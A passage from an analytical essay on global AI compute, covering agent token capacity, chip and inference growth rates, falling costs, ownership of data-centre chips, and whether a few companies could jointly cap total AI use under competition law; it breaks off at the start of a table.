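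*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, uses a different method and reaches a figure at the low end, 6.8 million agents worldwide in early 2026. It assumes that each agent generates 100 tokens a second, that eight chips together generate 3,000, and that providers keep half of that capacity in reserve. The total is 680 million tokens a second, close to Epoch's capacity figure for long inputs. The blog is a weak source, but most of the gap between its 6.8 million and the table's 14 million comes from the speed it assumes for each agent.

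### What a cap on each person's pace would do

To keep AI from working faster than people, someone could limit every session to 5 tokens a second. A single long task would then take up to seven times as long, and a user could not avoid the delay if each step depended on the last. But a user whose work can be divided could run seven agents instead of one and restore the original total output. The chips would not prevent this, because running larger batches of slower replies does not reduce a rack's total output as long as it has enough memory.

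A cap on each person's total use, counted across all of that person's agents, would do more. If each Meta employee were limited to the 150,000 output tokens a person could read in a day, the company's use would fall by more than four fifths. Elsewhere the effect would depend on how unequal use is. If the top 10% of ChatGPT users in Epoch's survey were limited to the average number of messages sent by the other 90%, total messages would fall by almost 60%. The total would return to its old level once the number of users had grown 2.4-fold.

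Even a cap this strict would probably let total output grow at least threefold. If all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users used their full 150,000 tokens a day, the total would be 2.1 billion output tokens a second. World use was 5 billion tokens a second including input, of which probably 200 to 600 million were output. A cap per person also doesn't limit the number of users. If everyone on earth used the full allowance, the total would be about 14 billion output tokens a second, more than twice the medium-input capacity.

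The creator of the agent program OpenClaw ran up a bill of $1.3 million in one month with 100 agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. A rule based on hours at the keyboard would have missed nearly all of that use. Counting each person's agents is also hard. A provider knows its accounts, but one person can have several, and a company's automated systems may not belong to any particular person.

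An employer can limit AI use more easily, because it knows its staff and pays the bill. Meta is building a system to track employees' token spending in real time and set limits on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports that the company was heading for billions of dollars in internal AI costs in 2026 and plans to introduce budgets and allocations from 2027. These are true caps on use, but Meta's aim is to save money, and others can use the chips it stops using.

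OpenAI has measured this kind of shift inside its own research organisation. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed, but researchers offset about 85% of that decline by moving computing to other models. A limit on one user or one model lowers total use only when nobody else wants the freed chips.

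People's attention still sets a looser limit, because agents need help. Over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents successfully completed for OpenAI's researchers over six months required at least one human intervention. If an agent needs two and a half minutes of a person's time for every hour it runs, one person can keep 24 agents going, which together write 840 tokens a second. About 7 million people doing this at once would use up the medium-input capacity. That is a fifth of the number who used Codex or Work each week in September 2026. If agents needed half as much help, 3.5 million people would be enough.

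## How fast the ceiling is rising

Enough people running agents could use up the capacity of the world's newest chips, but chipmakers keep adding to it. Published growth rates range from 2.5-fold to 13-fold a year because they measure different things. All four rates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| What changes | Change in a year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times as much | doubles in 9 months |
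| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 2.6 times as much | doubles in 8.7 months |
| Agent work that those chips could do | 4.6 times as much | doubles in 5.5 months |
| Cost of a fixed level of AI performance | one thirteenth | halves in 3.2 months |

The doubling time in months is 8.3 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The ceiling depends on all the chips sold so far and on how much work they can do. Quarterly sales add to that stock, and cost is what customers pay.

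### Sales and the total stock

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun to ship Rubin, its next generation, but Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in the company's accounts up to July 2026.

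Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It shipped about 65% more chips, roughly 800,000, and they were more powerful on average. One supplier's best quarter is weak evidence of the world's yearly growth rate, but it suggests that chip output had not plateaued.

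The stock grows at nearly the same rate as sales, as expected after a few years of steady growth, but it responds slowly when sales change. If the stock is 2.6 times as large as a year ago, chips sold within the last year make up about 62% of it. If chipmakers sold the same amount of computing power next year, the stock would still grow by about 62%, minus any old chips that owners retired. The ceiling would stop rising only if sales fell to the level of retirements.

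Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an older Epoch publication, estimates that the total stock has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, so it could be right for the whole period but too high for 2026.

### Memory, links between chips, and the Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents measure only how fast chips can calculate. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used this index and chip sales data to estimate how much agent work the world's chips could do. By this estimate, their capacity for agent work grew almost twice as much as their combined calculating speed.

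Inference capacity depends partly on memory, because chips spend much of their time fetching data when generating an answer, and because everything an agent has already read takes up space. Nvidia's GB300 racks have 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 13.4 in the GB200. With Kimi K2.6 loaded, a GB300 rack can hold about 4,500 agent sessions of 128,000 tokens each, while a GB200 rack can hold fewer than 3,000.

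Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes. If it is split across eight chips, each holds about 63 gigabytes, a third of a GB200 chip's memory. Splitting it across 72 chips reduces that to 7 gigabytes, so each chip has less to read at each step and more room for users' sessions. But the chips must then exchange results constantly, which works only if the links between them are fast enough.

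The links between chips can greatly affect how much each chip produces. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis measurements of Nvidia's B200 running DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model. Each chip produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. A count in H100-equivalents would give the chip the same capacity in both settings. Agents put extra load on the links because, as SemiAnalysis explains, a provider has to move their stored context quickly between machines.

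The two growth rates also imply that, if the old chips' performance did not change, the new chips did 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as the old ones. Over the year, total arithmetic capacity grew to 2.6 times its starting level and agent capacity grew to 4.6 times. The new chips therefore added 1.6 times the old stock's arithmetic capacity and 3.6 times its agent capacity, and 3.6 divided by 1.6 is 2.25.

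Agent capacity will keep growing 4.6-fold a year only if each generation of chips improves on the last by a similar margin. If chipmakers sold the same kinds of chips for another year and total arithmetic grew 2.6-fold again, agent capacity would grow only about threefold, because the new chips would no longer be so much better than the average chip in the existing stock. Nvidia's Rubin generation may bring a similar improvement. It probably contributed little or nothing to the 4.6-fold growth, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of it by July.

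Software can raise output without new hardware. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X chip produced 192 tokens a second with one model in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source inference program. This nineteenfold gain mostly means that the first version used the chip badly, and companies with good engineers had probably avoided such waste already. Still, the gain is a reason to treat any forecast based only on hardware as low.

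### The falling cost of the same performance

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles.

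In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

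Multiplying this rate by the growth in chips overstates how many more tasks the world can do. If the world has 2.6 times as much computing power and each task costs a thirteenth as much, the result is 34 times as many tasks. But this counts cheaper hardware twice, and it includes price cuts that come from lower profits, which don't add computing capacity.

Suppose a task takes 8 units of computing at $1 each, and the provider charges $13. A year later the same task takes 2 units at 50 cents each, and competition has forced the provider to sell at cost, for $1. The price has fallen 13-fold. If the world's chips can now supply 2.6 times as many units, they can do 10.4 times as many of these tasks, because each task takes a quarter as much computing. The lower price per unit is already reflected in the 2.6, because it helped the world afford more units. The provider's lost profit doesn't add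 capacity.

Nobody has separated these causes well for the real 13-fold decline, but there is some evidence that competition accounts for part of it. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* compared the lowest prices for models at various levels of performance and found much smaller declines when it included only models with open licences. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so profit margins on these models are probably thin from the start, while the price of a closed model has further to fall when a rival catches up.

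Another way of measuring prices gives a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices to a scale of model capability based on benchmark scores. At constant quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A 40% fall is a 1.7-fold decline, far less than 13-fold.

Both results can be right. Roodman and Bye always pick the cheapest model that reaches a given score and count the cost of a whole answer. Zhu estimates how price varies with capability across all models on sale and uses the price per token, which misses any savings from shorter answers. Zhu also looked at the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, too few to test Epoch's result.

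Perhaps Zhu's most useful finding for the ceiling is that the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. All of the decline in quality-adjusted prices came from better models at similar prices. Customers who keep doing the same tasks need less computing for them each year, while those who always move to the best model get better work without paying less per token. Total demand for chips depends on how many customers are in each group.

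### Supply against demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, for a fixed model and context length, was growing 3.4-fold a year. Arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower of the two limits growth in token production. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens Google processed and by Exponential View's worldwide estimate.

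At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. The table starts with world use at 5 billion tokens a second and capacity at 65 billion, which is what the newest racks could process with the longest inputs. Both figures include input tokens.

| Years from the start | Demand, tokens per second | Capacity, tokens per second | Demand as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 billion | 65 billion | 8% |
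| 1 | 50 billion | 220 billion | 23% |
| 2 | 500 billion | 750 billion | 67% |
| 3 | 5,000 billion | 2,550 billion | 196% |

Demand would overtake capacity in just under two and a half years. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year instead, as it recently did for agents, this would happen about 11 months later. The starting margin matters more. If most chips were doing research and every request went to a large model with long inputs, the racks might process only 7 billion tokens a second, and demand would overtake capacity in about four months.

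Use cannot exceed capacity, so providers would have to raise prices, ration access, or move customers to smaller models before projected demand reached capacity. Demand is also unlikely to keep growing tenfold a year for three years, which would multiply it by a thousand.

The tenfold figure is a weak guide to how much computing people want, because some models need much less computing per token than others. Suppose that users took one billion tokens a second from a large model last year. This year they take the same number, plus nine billion a second from a small model that needs a tenth as much computing per token. The token count has grown tenfold, but the load on the chips has grown only 1.9 times. Google's AI summaries in search results have probably also raised the token count by more than the load.

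Token counts can also understate the load. When a request's input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens while its output stays at 1,000, the count rises about 14-fold. By Epoch's estimate of what the racks can do, the load rises 40-fold unless the provider reuses stored text. Agents make such long requests common. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, cites OpenRouter data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

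Prices also fell over the same period. Epoch notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2, and that GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 when it came out. Lower prices therefore caused some of the growth in tokens.

Revenue provides a rough check on growth in demand, since customers pay more for a token from a large model than from a small one. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). If revenue per unit of computing stayed roughly constant, demand for computing also grew about fivefold. That is nearly twice as fast as the stock's arithmetic capacity grew, but only slightly faster than growth in the number of agents it can run. The gap between supply and demand may therefore be much narrower than a comparison of 3.4 with 10 suggests.

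Even so, the leading developers' spending on computing is growing faster than the world's stock of computing power. Anthropic's spending has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Unless they paid more per chip, both companies must have been taking a growing share of the world's computing power, which they cannot do indefinitely.

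### Signs of easing in late 2026

The shortage seems to have eased at some companies by late 2026, but not ended. OpenAI doubled the limits on its Pro plans at the end of October. But in the third quarter, Anthropic spent half its computing budget on expensive short-term contracts, which it probably wouldn't have done if cheaper chips had been immediately available. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

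List prices in the first half of 2026 are consistent with a chip shortage. Zhu found no fall in the quality-adjusted price per token from January to July 2026, with a best estimate of a rise of about 5% and an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Scarce chips would have this effect, but so would a lack of cheaper or more capable new models. Half of the total decline since January 2025 came in February and September 2025, when companies released such models, so a flat half-year is not very surprising.

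Ordinary users could still have access to AI if the shortage worsened. Epoch AI expects that the largest models would become more expensive, companies would reserve them for valuable work such as programming, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Small models improve so fast that those users might soon have one as good as the model they had lost.

### What could slow the rise

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that AI chips need, currently limits how much AI hardware manufacturers can make, according to Li and Bye. More processor factories would not help until memory production caught up. Newer chips also use more of this memory. A GB300 has about 54% more than a GB200, so memory makers would have to raise output by about half to supply the same number of chips. The extra memory is useful, especially for agents, but it means the number of chips can grow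 more slowly than the memory supply.

Chips also can't run until they have a building and a power connection. If that takes six months and sales follow the recent trend, only about 62% of the computing power sold is running at any time. A constant delay lowers the ceiling without slowing its growth, but a lengthening delay also slows growth. If the delay went from three months to six over a year, the amount of computing power running would roughly double instead of growing 2.6-fold.

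Construction kept pace with chips until at least the middle of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents that month to 300,000 by June 2025. These giant sites are the hardest to supply with power, but there are only a few of them, and the average project may still be late. Local opposition could delay projects by holding up permits, and some proposed laws could delay them too. Some of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for already depends on suppliers obtaining permits.

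Electricity will become a problem if efficiency does not improve. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it drew 30 gigawatts and its electricity use grew as fast as computing capacity, it would draw more than 500 gigawatts in three years. But new chips do more computing per watt, so power use can grow more slowly than capacity.

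Koparkar claims that Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agents' programming tasks, at a thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Nvidia made the measurements itself, and "up to" presumably refers to the most favourable setting. Even if the typical gain is only threefold, a data centre that cannot get more electricity could triple its output by replacing its chips. A power shortage would then slow growth less than a memory shortage, because replacement chips need memory too.

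Money may become scarce sooner than electricity. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To increase spending further, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. The St. Louis Fed, part of the US central bank, estimates that AI-related investment already accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

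If the price of computing power falls by a third each year, the amount sold can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if spending rises by two thirds a year. At that rate, annual spending would grow from hundreds of billions of dollars to several trillion in five years. Investors would finance that only if they expected AI revenue to grow along with it, so growth in chip sales will probably slow within the next few years, even if every factory and power station is finished on time.

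### The forecast of a glut

The shortage could also turn into a surplus. Li and Bye estimated from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory between 2025 and 2027 that the resulting chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once with frontier models (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, while the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents.

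It isn't clear that anyone would pay for so much work. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At that revenue, the companies would have to either cut prices to between a fifth and two fifths of today's level or leave unsold roughly 60% to 80% of the capacity meant for paying customers.

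The price cut is the more likely outcome, at least in part. The cost of a fixed level of performance has been falling much faster than that, so prices in late 2027 will probably be lower than today's. Lower prices would also make more uses of agents worthwhile. A glut for investors could therefore mean cheap and plentiful AI for everyone else, with very few chips idle. It would still ruin some companies that had borrowed expecting prices to hold.

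The evidence for a shortage in 2026 is stronger than the evidence for a glut in 2027, because OpenAI and Anthropic turned work away, while the glut depends on a forecast of demand. Li and Bye treat demand as the main uncertainty, and they note that construction could delay the hardware. A shortage and a glut could also occur together if customers waited for the best model, which needs the newest racks, while older chips found few users.

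A glut would make the ceiling rise more slowly, since companies with unsold capacity would order fewer chips, but it would not lower it. Installed chips would keep working. If their owner went bankrupt, creditors could sell them to a buyer who would have reason to run them as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and upkeep.

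## Who controls the chips, and whether they could hold total use down

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all the chips. Together, these companies could probably hold total AI use below the chips' capacity for some months. Doing so for years would be much harder, because other companies would have chips, models and a good reason to serve the customers these companies turned away.

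### Chip makers, owners and developers

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had supplied about half of all AI chips and over 66% of the AI computing power in use, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines for etching the finest features onto silicon. Huawei, whose chips made up about 6% of the total in 2025, relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

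TSMC could slow the growth of AI use more than any other company, by making fewer chips. It could not reduce use, because buyers would still run the chips they already have, and better software would keep raising those chips' output.

Data centre owners decide what happens to those existing chips. Google has the largest share, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figures for the other four American companies come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which used the same data.

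| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 5 million | about 24% |

Epoch AI calculates that the five American companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owes its lead to its own chips, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. It is also the only company with a leading position in chip design, data centres and models.

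A chip's owner doesn't always decide what it does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the owners rent chips to others, run their own AI laboratories, and use AI in products such as search and advertising, and that outsiders don't know which use is largest. While a rental contract runs, the customer decides what the chips do, so Microsoft could not immediately halve OpenAI's use of rented chips without breaking its contract.

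Developers therefore control a different set of chips from the ones they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025 across research, training and serving customers. The last column is based on the assumption that chips with the combined computing power of 16 million H100s were running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of running chips |
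|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them; if it takes six, 12 million were running and their share was about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The remaining chips ran other companies' models, including open-weight ones, as well as image generators and the systems that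 choose posts and advertisements on social media.

OpenAI and Anthropic have probably increased their share since. If both quadruple their computing power each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold, their combined share would double in about 19 months and rise from 18% to 43% by the end of 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan more than 20 gigawatts of computing for the two developers by the end of 2028, about six times what they had at the end of 2025. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip of its own. If these plans succeed, the developers will depend less on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and limiting AI use will depend more on the developers' consent.

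But developers don't control every copy of their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Epoch AI estimates that these sales brought in 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models in 2025. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of that revenue. If OpenAI halved its customers' limits, many of those customers could presumably buy the same model from Microsoft.

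### Chips for research and chips for customers

Developers partly choose how much computing is available to customers, because they also use their chips for research. Heim cites reports that research and development takes about 60% of AI companies' computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than half of its computing for research in 2024, then split it about evenly between research and customers in 2025. It also estimates that Anthropic used most of its computing for research and training in 2025.

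A small change in how a company divides its chips between research and customers can have a large effect on how many people it can serve. If it uses 60% of its chips for research, lowering that to 50% lets it serve a quarter more customers, and raising it to 70% means serving a quarter fewer. If it stopped research entirely, it could serve two and a half times as many, though its models would soon fall behind.

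A developer could hold down customers' use without leaving chips idle by lowering usage limits and giving the freed chips to its researchers, who could then produce a better model sooner. That is cheaper than switching chips off, but it doesn't necessarily reduce total AI use. Researchers run agents too, and OpenAI's researchers use far more tokens per person than almost any customer. A better model would also attract more customers later.

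Money limits how far a developer can go in this direction. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and took in about $13 billion, since its revenue reached a rate of $20 billion a year only towards the end of the year. If it had served half as many customers at the same prices and spent the same on computing, the gap would have grown from about $3 billion to more than $9 billion, not counting salaries. Investors cover such gaps because they expect OpenAI to grow, and they would be less willing to do so if it were shrinking on purpose.

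Google can also rent its chips to other companies. Its finance chief said that about half of its computing for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that the share would be slightly higher in 2026. Google Cloud rents chips to Anthropic and others, and also serves Google's own Gemini models to businesses, so the two uses compete for the same chips.

### Google's limit on Meta's use of Gemini

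Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Financial Times on 28 June. Neither company confirmed the report. According to Reuters' *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026), the shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. Several other Google customers also got less than they wanted, but Meta was affected most because its demand was exceptionally high.

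Google reportedly limited Meta's use of Gemini for coding and chatbots (Dent, 2026, *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*). Meta had also used Gemini to automate safety work, such as removing harmful posts and scams, which Gemini did better than Meta's own Llama models.

Meta responded by telling staff to use tokens more efficiently and by moving more of its work to its own newer model, Muse Spark. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) presents the move as part of a wider effort to depend less on outside providers. Meta also faced billions of dollars in internal AI costs that year, so it might have made both changes even without Google's limit, though the shortage probably made them more urgent.

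A provider of a closed model can refuse any customer more of that model, whatever the customer owns or is willing to pay. Google restricted Meta's access to Gemini even though Meta was among the largest buyers of Google's AI services, according to IANS's *Google restricts Meta's access to Gemini AI capacity amid computing constraints* (2026). Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI was using, but it could not run Gemini on its own chips because Google doesn't release the model's parameters.

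Google had much less power over total use. Suppose Google's chips can do 100 units of work, Meta wants 30 and everyone else wants 90. If Google gives Meta 15 and the others 85, its chips do 100 units, the same as if Meta had received 30 and the others 70. If Meta then uses Muse Spark on other chips for 10 of the 15 units Google denied it, the total rises to 110. The limit determined who got Google's capacity, and it pushed some of the remaining work onto chips that Google doesn't control.

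The real numbers are unknown, but Google's accounts are consistent with this picture. Google Cloud's revenue reached $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would have been higher with more computing power. The backlog of orders nearly doubled in three months. Google also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, so it was trying to remove the limit. It had a commercial reason to hurry, because it may never win back the projects that Meta moves to Muse Spark.

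### What a few companies could do together

To hold down total use, several companies would have to do deliberately, and at the same time, what Google did to Meta because it was short of chips. They already have most of the means. The five largest owners and SpaceX together hold about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, so six chief executives could reach an agreement covering most of it. Providers count every token for billing, and their software already refuses requests above a customer's limit. They can also change the limits quickly, as OpenAI did when it doubled the allowances on its Pro plans in October 2026.

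If the five largest owners halved all the AI work on their chips tomorrow, including their tenants' work, the world's total would fall by about 35%. Nobody else could make up the difference within weeks, because chips take months to order and install. A cut like this could matter a great deal in an emergency, such as the discovery that a widely used model was helping people break into hospital computers.

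The effect would fade as other owners expanded. They hold about 29% of the computing power and would need the equivalent of 64%, a little over twice what they have, to bring the total back to where it was. If their capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did, they would get there in about six months. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with arithmetic power, they would need ten months. They might grow even faster, since the five would have stopped buying chips they had no use for.

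A milder agreement would have the same weakness. If the five froze their AI work at today's level and everyone else's grew 4.6-fold, total work would double within a year. Someone who only wants to give society more time to adapt might consider that a success, since it is much slower than 4.6-fold growth. But the five's share of the work would fall from 71% to about 35% as competitors gained ground, and they would be unlikely to accept that for long.

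Other owners may not need new chips. Even if their chips are half as productive as Epoch AI's estimate for the newest Nvidia racks, they could process over 20 billion tokens a second, roughly three times what the world was using in mid-2026. These chips are now used for other work, and their capacity would be much lower if every request went to a very large model. But a customer who had lost access to Claude would probably outbid many of their current users.

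### Rivals that rent to each other

AI companies that compete for customers also rent chips to each other. SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic and has also agreed to supply Google. Google supplies computing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta's agreement with Google is worth $10 billion over six years, and Meta also has agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom is to provide Google-designed chips to Anthropic for several gigawatts of new data centres.

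With so much trade in chips, a company doesn't keep its chips out of use by limiting its own customers. If Google served less Gemini, it could rent the spare chips to Anthropic, which would use them to serve more Claude. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, so leaving them idle would have cost an owner more income than a year before.

The same trade also gives the large owners some power over their rivals. Google and Amazon could refuse to renew Anthropic's contracts, and Anthropic could not replace that much capacity quickly. An agreement among owners could therefore restrain developers that had not joined it, once their contracts ended. But each owner would lose a very large tenant, and any owner outside the agreement would gladly take that tenant. The 20 gigawatts that Broadcom is helping to finance would weaken this pressure further.

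Customers can switch even more easily than landlords can. A developer whose software uses one provider's API can usually move to another with modest changes, and many programs already let the user pick a model from a menu. In 2026 switching was sometimes pointless because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all short of capacity, but then the chips were already limiting total use, and an agreement between the companies would have added nothing. Limiting use deliberately only has an effect when there is spare capacity, which is also when a competitor can most easily take the customers.

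People can also switch to a smaller model at the same provider. If Anthropic limited only its largest model, many subscribers would use a smaller one. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its researchers similarly shifted most of the freed computing to other models. A smaller model does less with each token, so some of the work couldn't be moved, but simple work such as summaries and routine code changes would hardly be affected.

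### Open-weight models on other people's chips

Open-weight models are the most serious problem for a limit on use enforced by developers alone. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to the 1 June issue of *The Epoch Brief*. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held use of their best models at a fixed level for a year, anyone could download an equally good model after about four months and run it without their permission. For the remaining eight months, the limit would cover only work that needed a better model.

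Open-weight models need chips, and the largest need many. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run open-weight models for customers in their own data centres. If these companies took part in the throttle and counted all AI work on their chips, the limit would cover the open-weight models they run. The objection about open-weight models is therefore strong against a throttle by developers but much weaker against one by chip owners.

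Some open-weight use would remain outside any such agreement. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad, and they develop many of the best open-weight models. They would have no obvious reason to join an American agreement, and staying out could bring them customers worldwide. Smaller cloud companies in many countries could serve the same models. Small open-weight models also run on ordinary laptops, where data-centre owners can't meter their use, but these models do little of the heavy agent work that uses up capacity.

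The lag matters less for a short limit on the newest models. Until somebody else catches up, a developer that releases a model can keep its use as low as it likes without anyone else's agreement. A few months may be enough to repair a security flaw or to let hospitals and banks prepare, but so short a limit can't keep the whole economy's use of AI at a pace people can oversee.

### Competition law

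An agreement between competitors to produce less is close to a textbook violation of competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat plain agreements to restrict output much as they treat price-fixing. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty lists agreements to limit or control production among those it prohibits. A joint limit on AI use would raise prices for customers, whatever its purpose.

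The companies could argue that their purpose was safety, but American courts have been unreceptive to that kind of defence. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Court ruled that this could not justify suppressing competition. The companies might have a better chance in Europe, where the law can exempt agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm. Nobody has tested either body of law on a limit to AI use, but an agreement to withhold one dangerous function would probably be easier to defend than a cap on total output.

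A company may generally limit its own sales without breaking these laws, as Google did with Meta. Several companies could even do so at the same time without discussing it, but each would have to trust the others to continue. If five providers of equal size each cut their output by a fifth, one that quietly returned to its old level would sell 25% more than it had under the cut, at the higher prices the cut had produced. The law forbids the usual ways of building that trust, such as a written agreement with penalties. A government could solve this problem by imposing the limit itself.

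### What a working throttle would need

The agreement would have to cover the owners of nearly all large data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, the larger independent clouds such as CoreWeave, and the main Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to join once they owned much of their hardware. Chip makers could help by refusing to supply companies that did not join, but they could not replace the owners in the agreement. The limit would also have to cover the companies' own research, or they could move chips from serving customers to running agents for their staff.

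The participants would then need to choose a unit to cap. Tokens are easy to count, but the computing a token requires and the value it provides vary greatly between models. Customers under a token cap would move to the most capable model they could afford and get more done with the same number of tokens. Developers also decide how their models divide text into tokens, so a company could fit more text into each one. A cap on requests would be worse, since an agent can do hours of work on a single request.

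Data-centre owners can count chip-hours and electricity whatever model is running. Both have the opposite weakness, because the same chip-hour or kilowatt-hour produces more AI work each year. The time in which such a cap drifts by 10% follows from the yearly gain:

months until reset = 12 × ln(1.1) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

| What the agreement caps | Yearly gain in work per unit | Reset needed every | Cap after one year, if work is to stay constant |
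|---|---|---|---|
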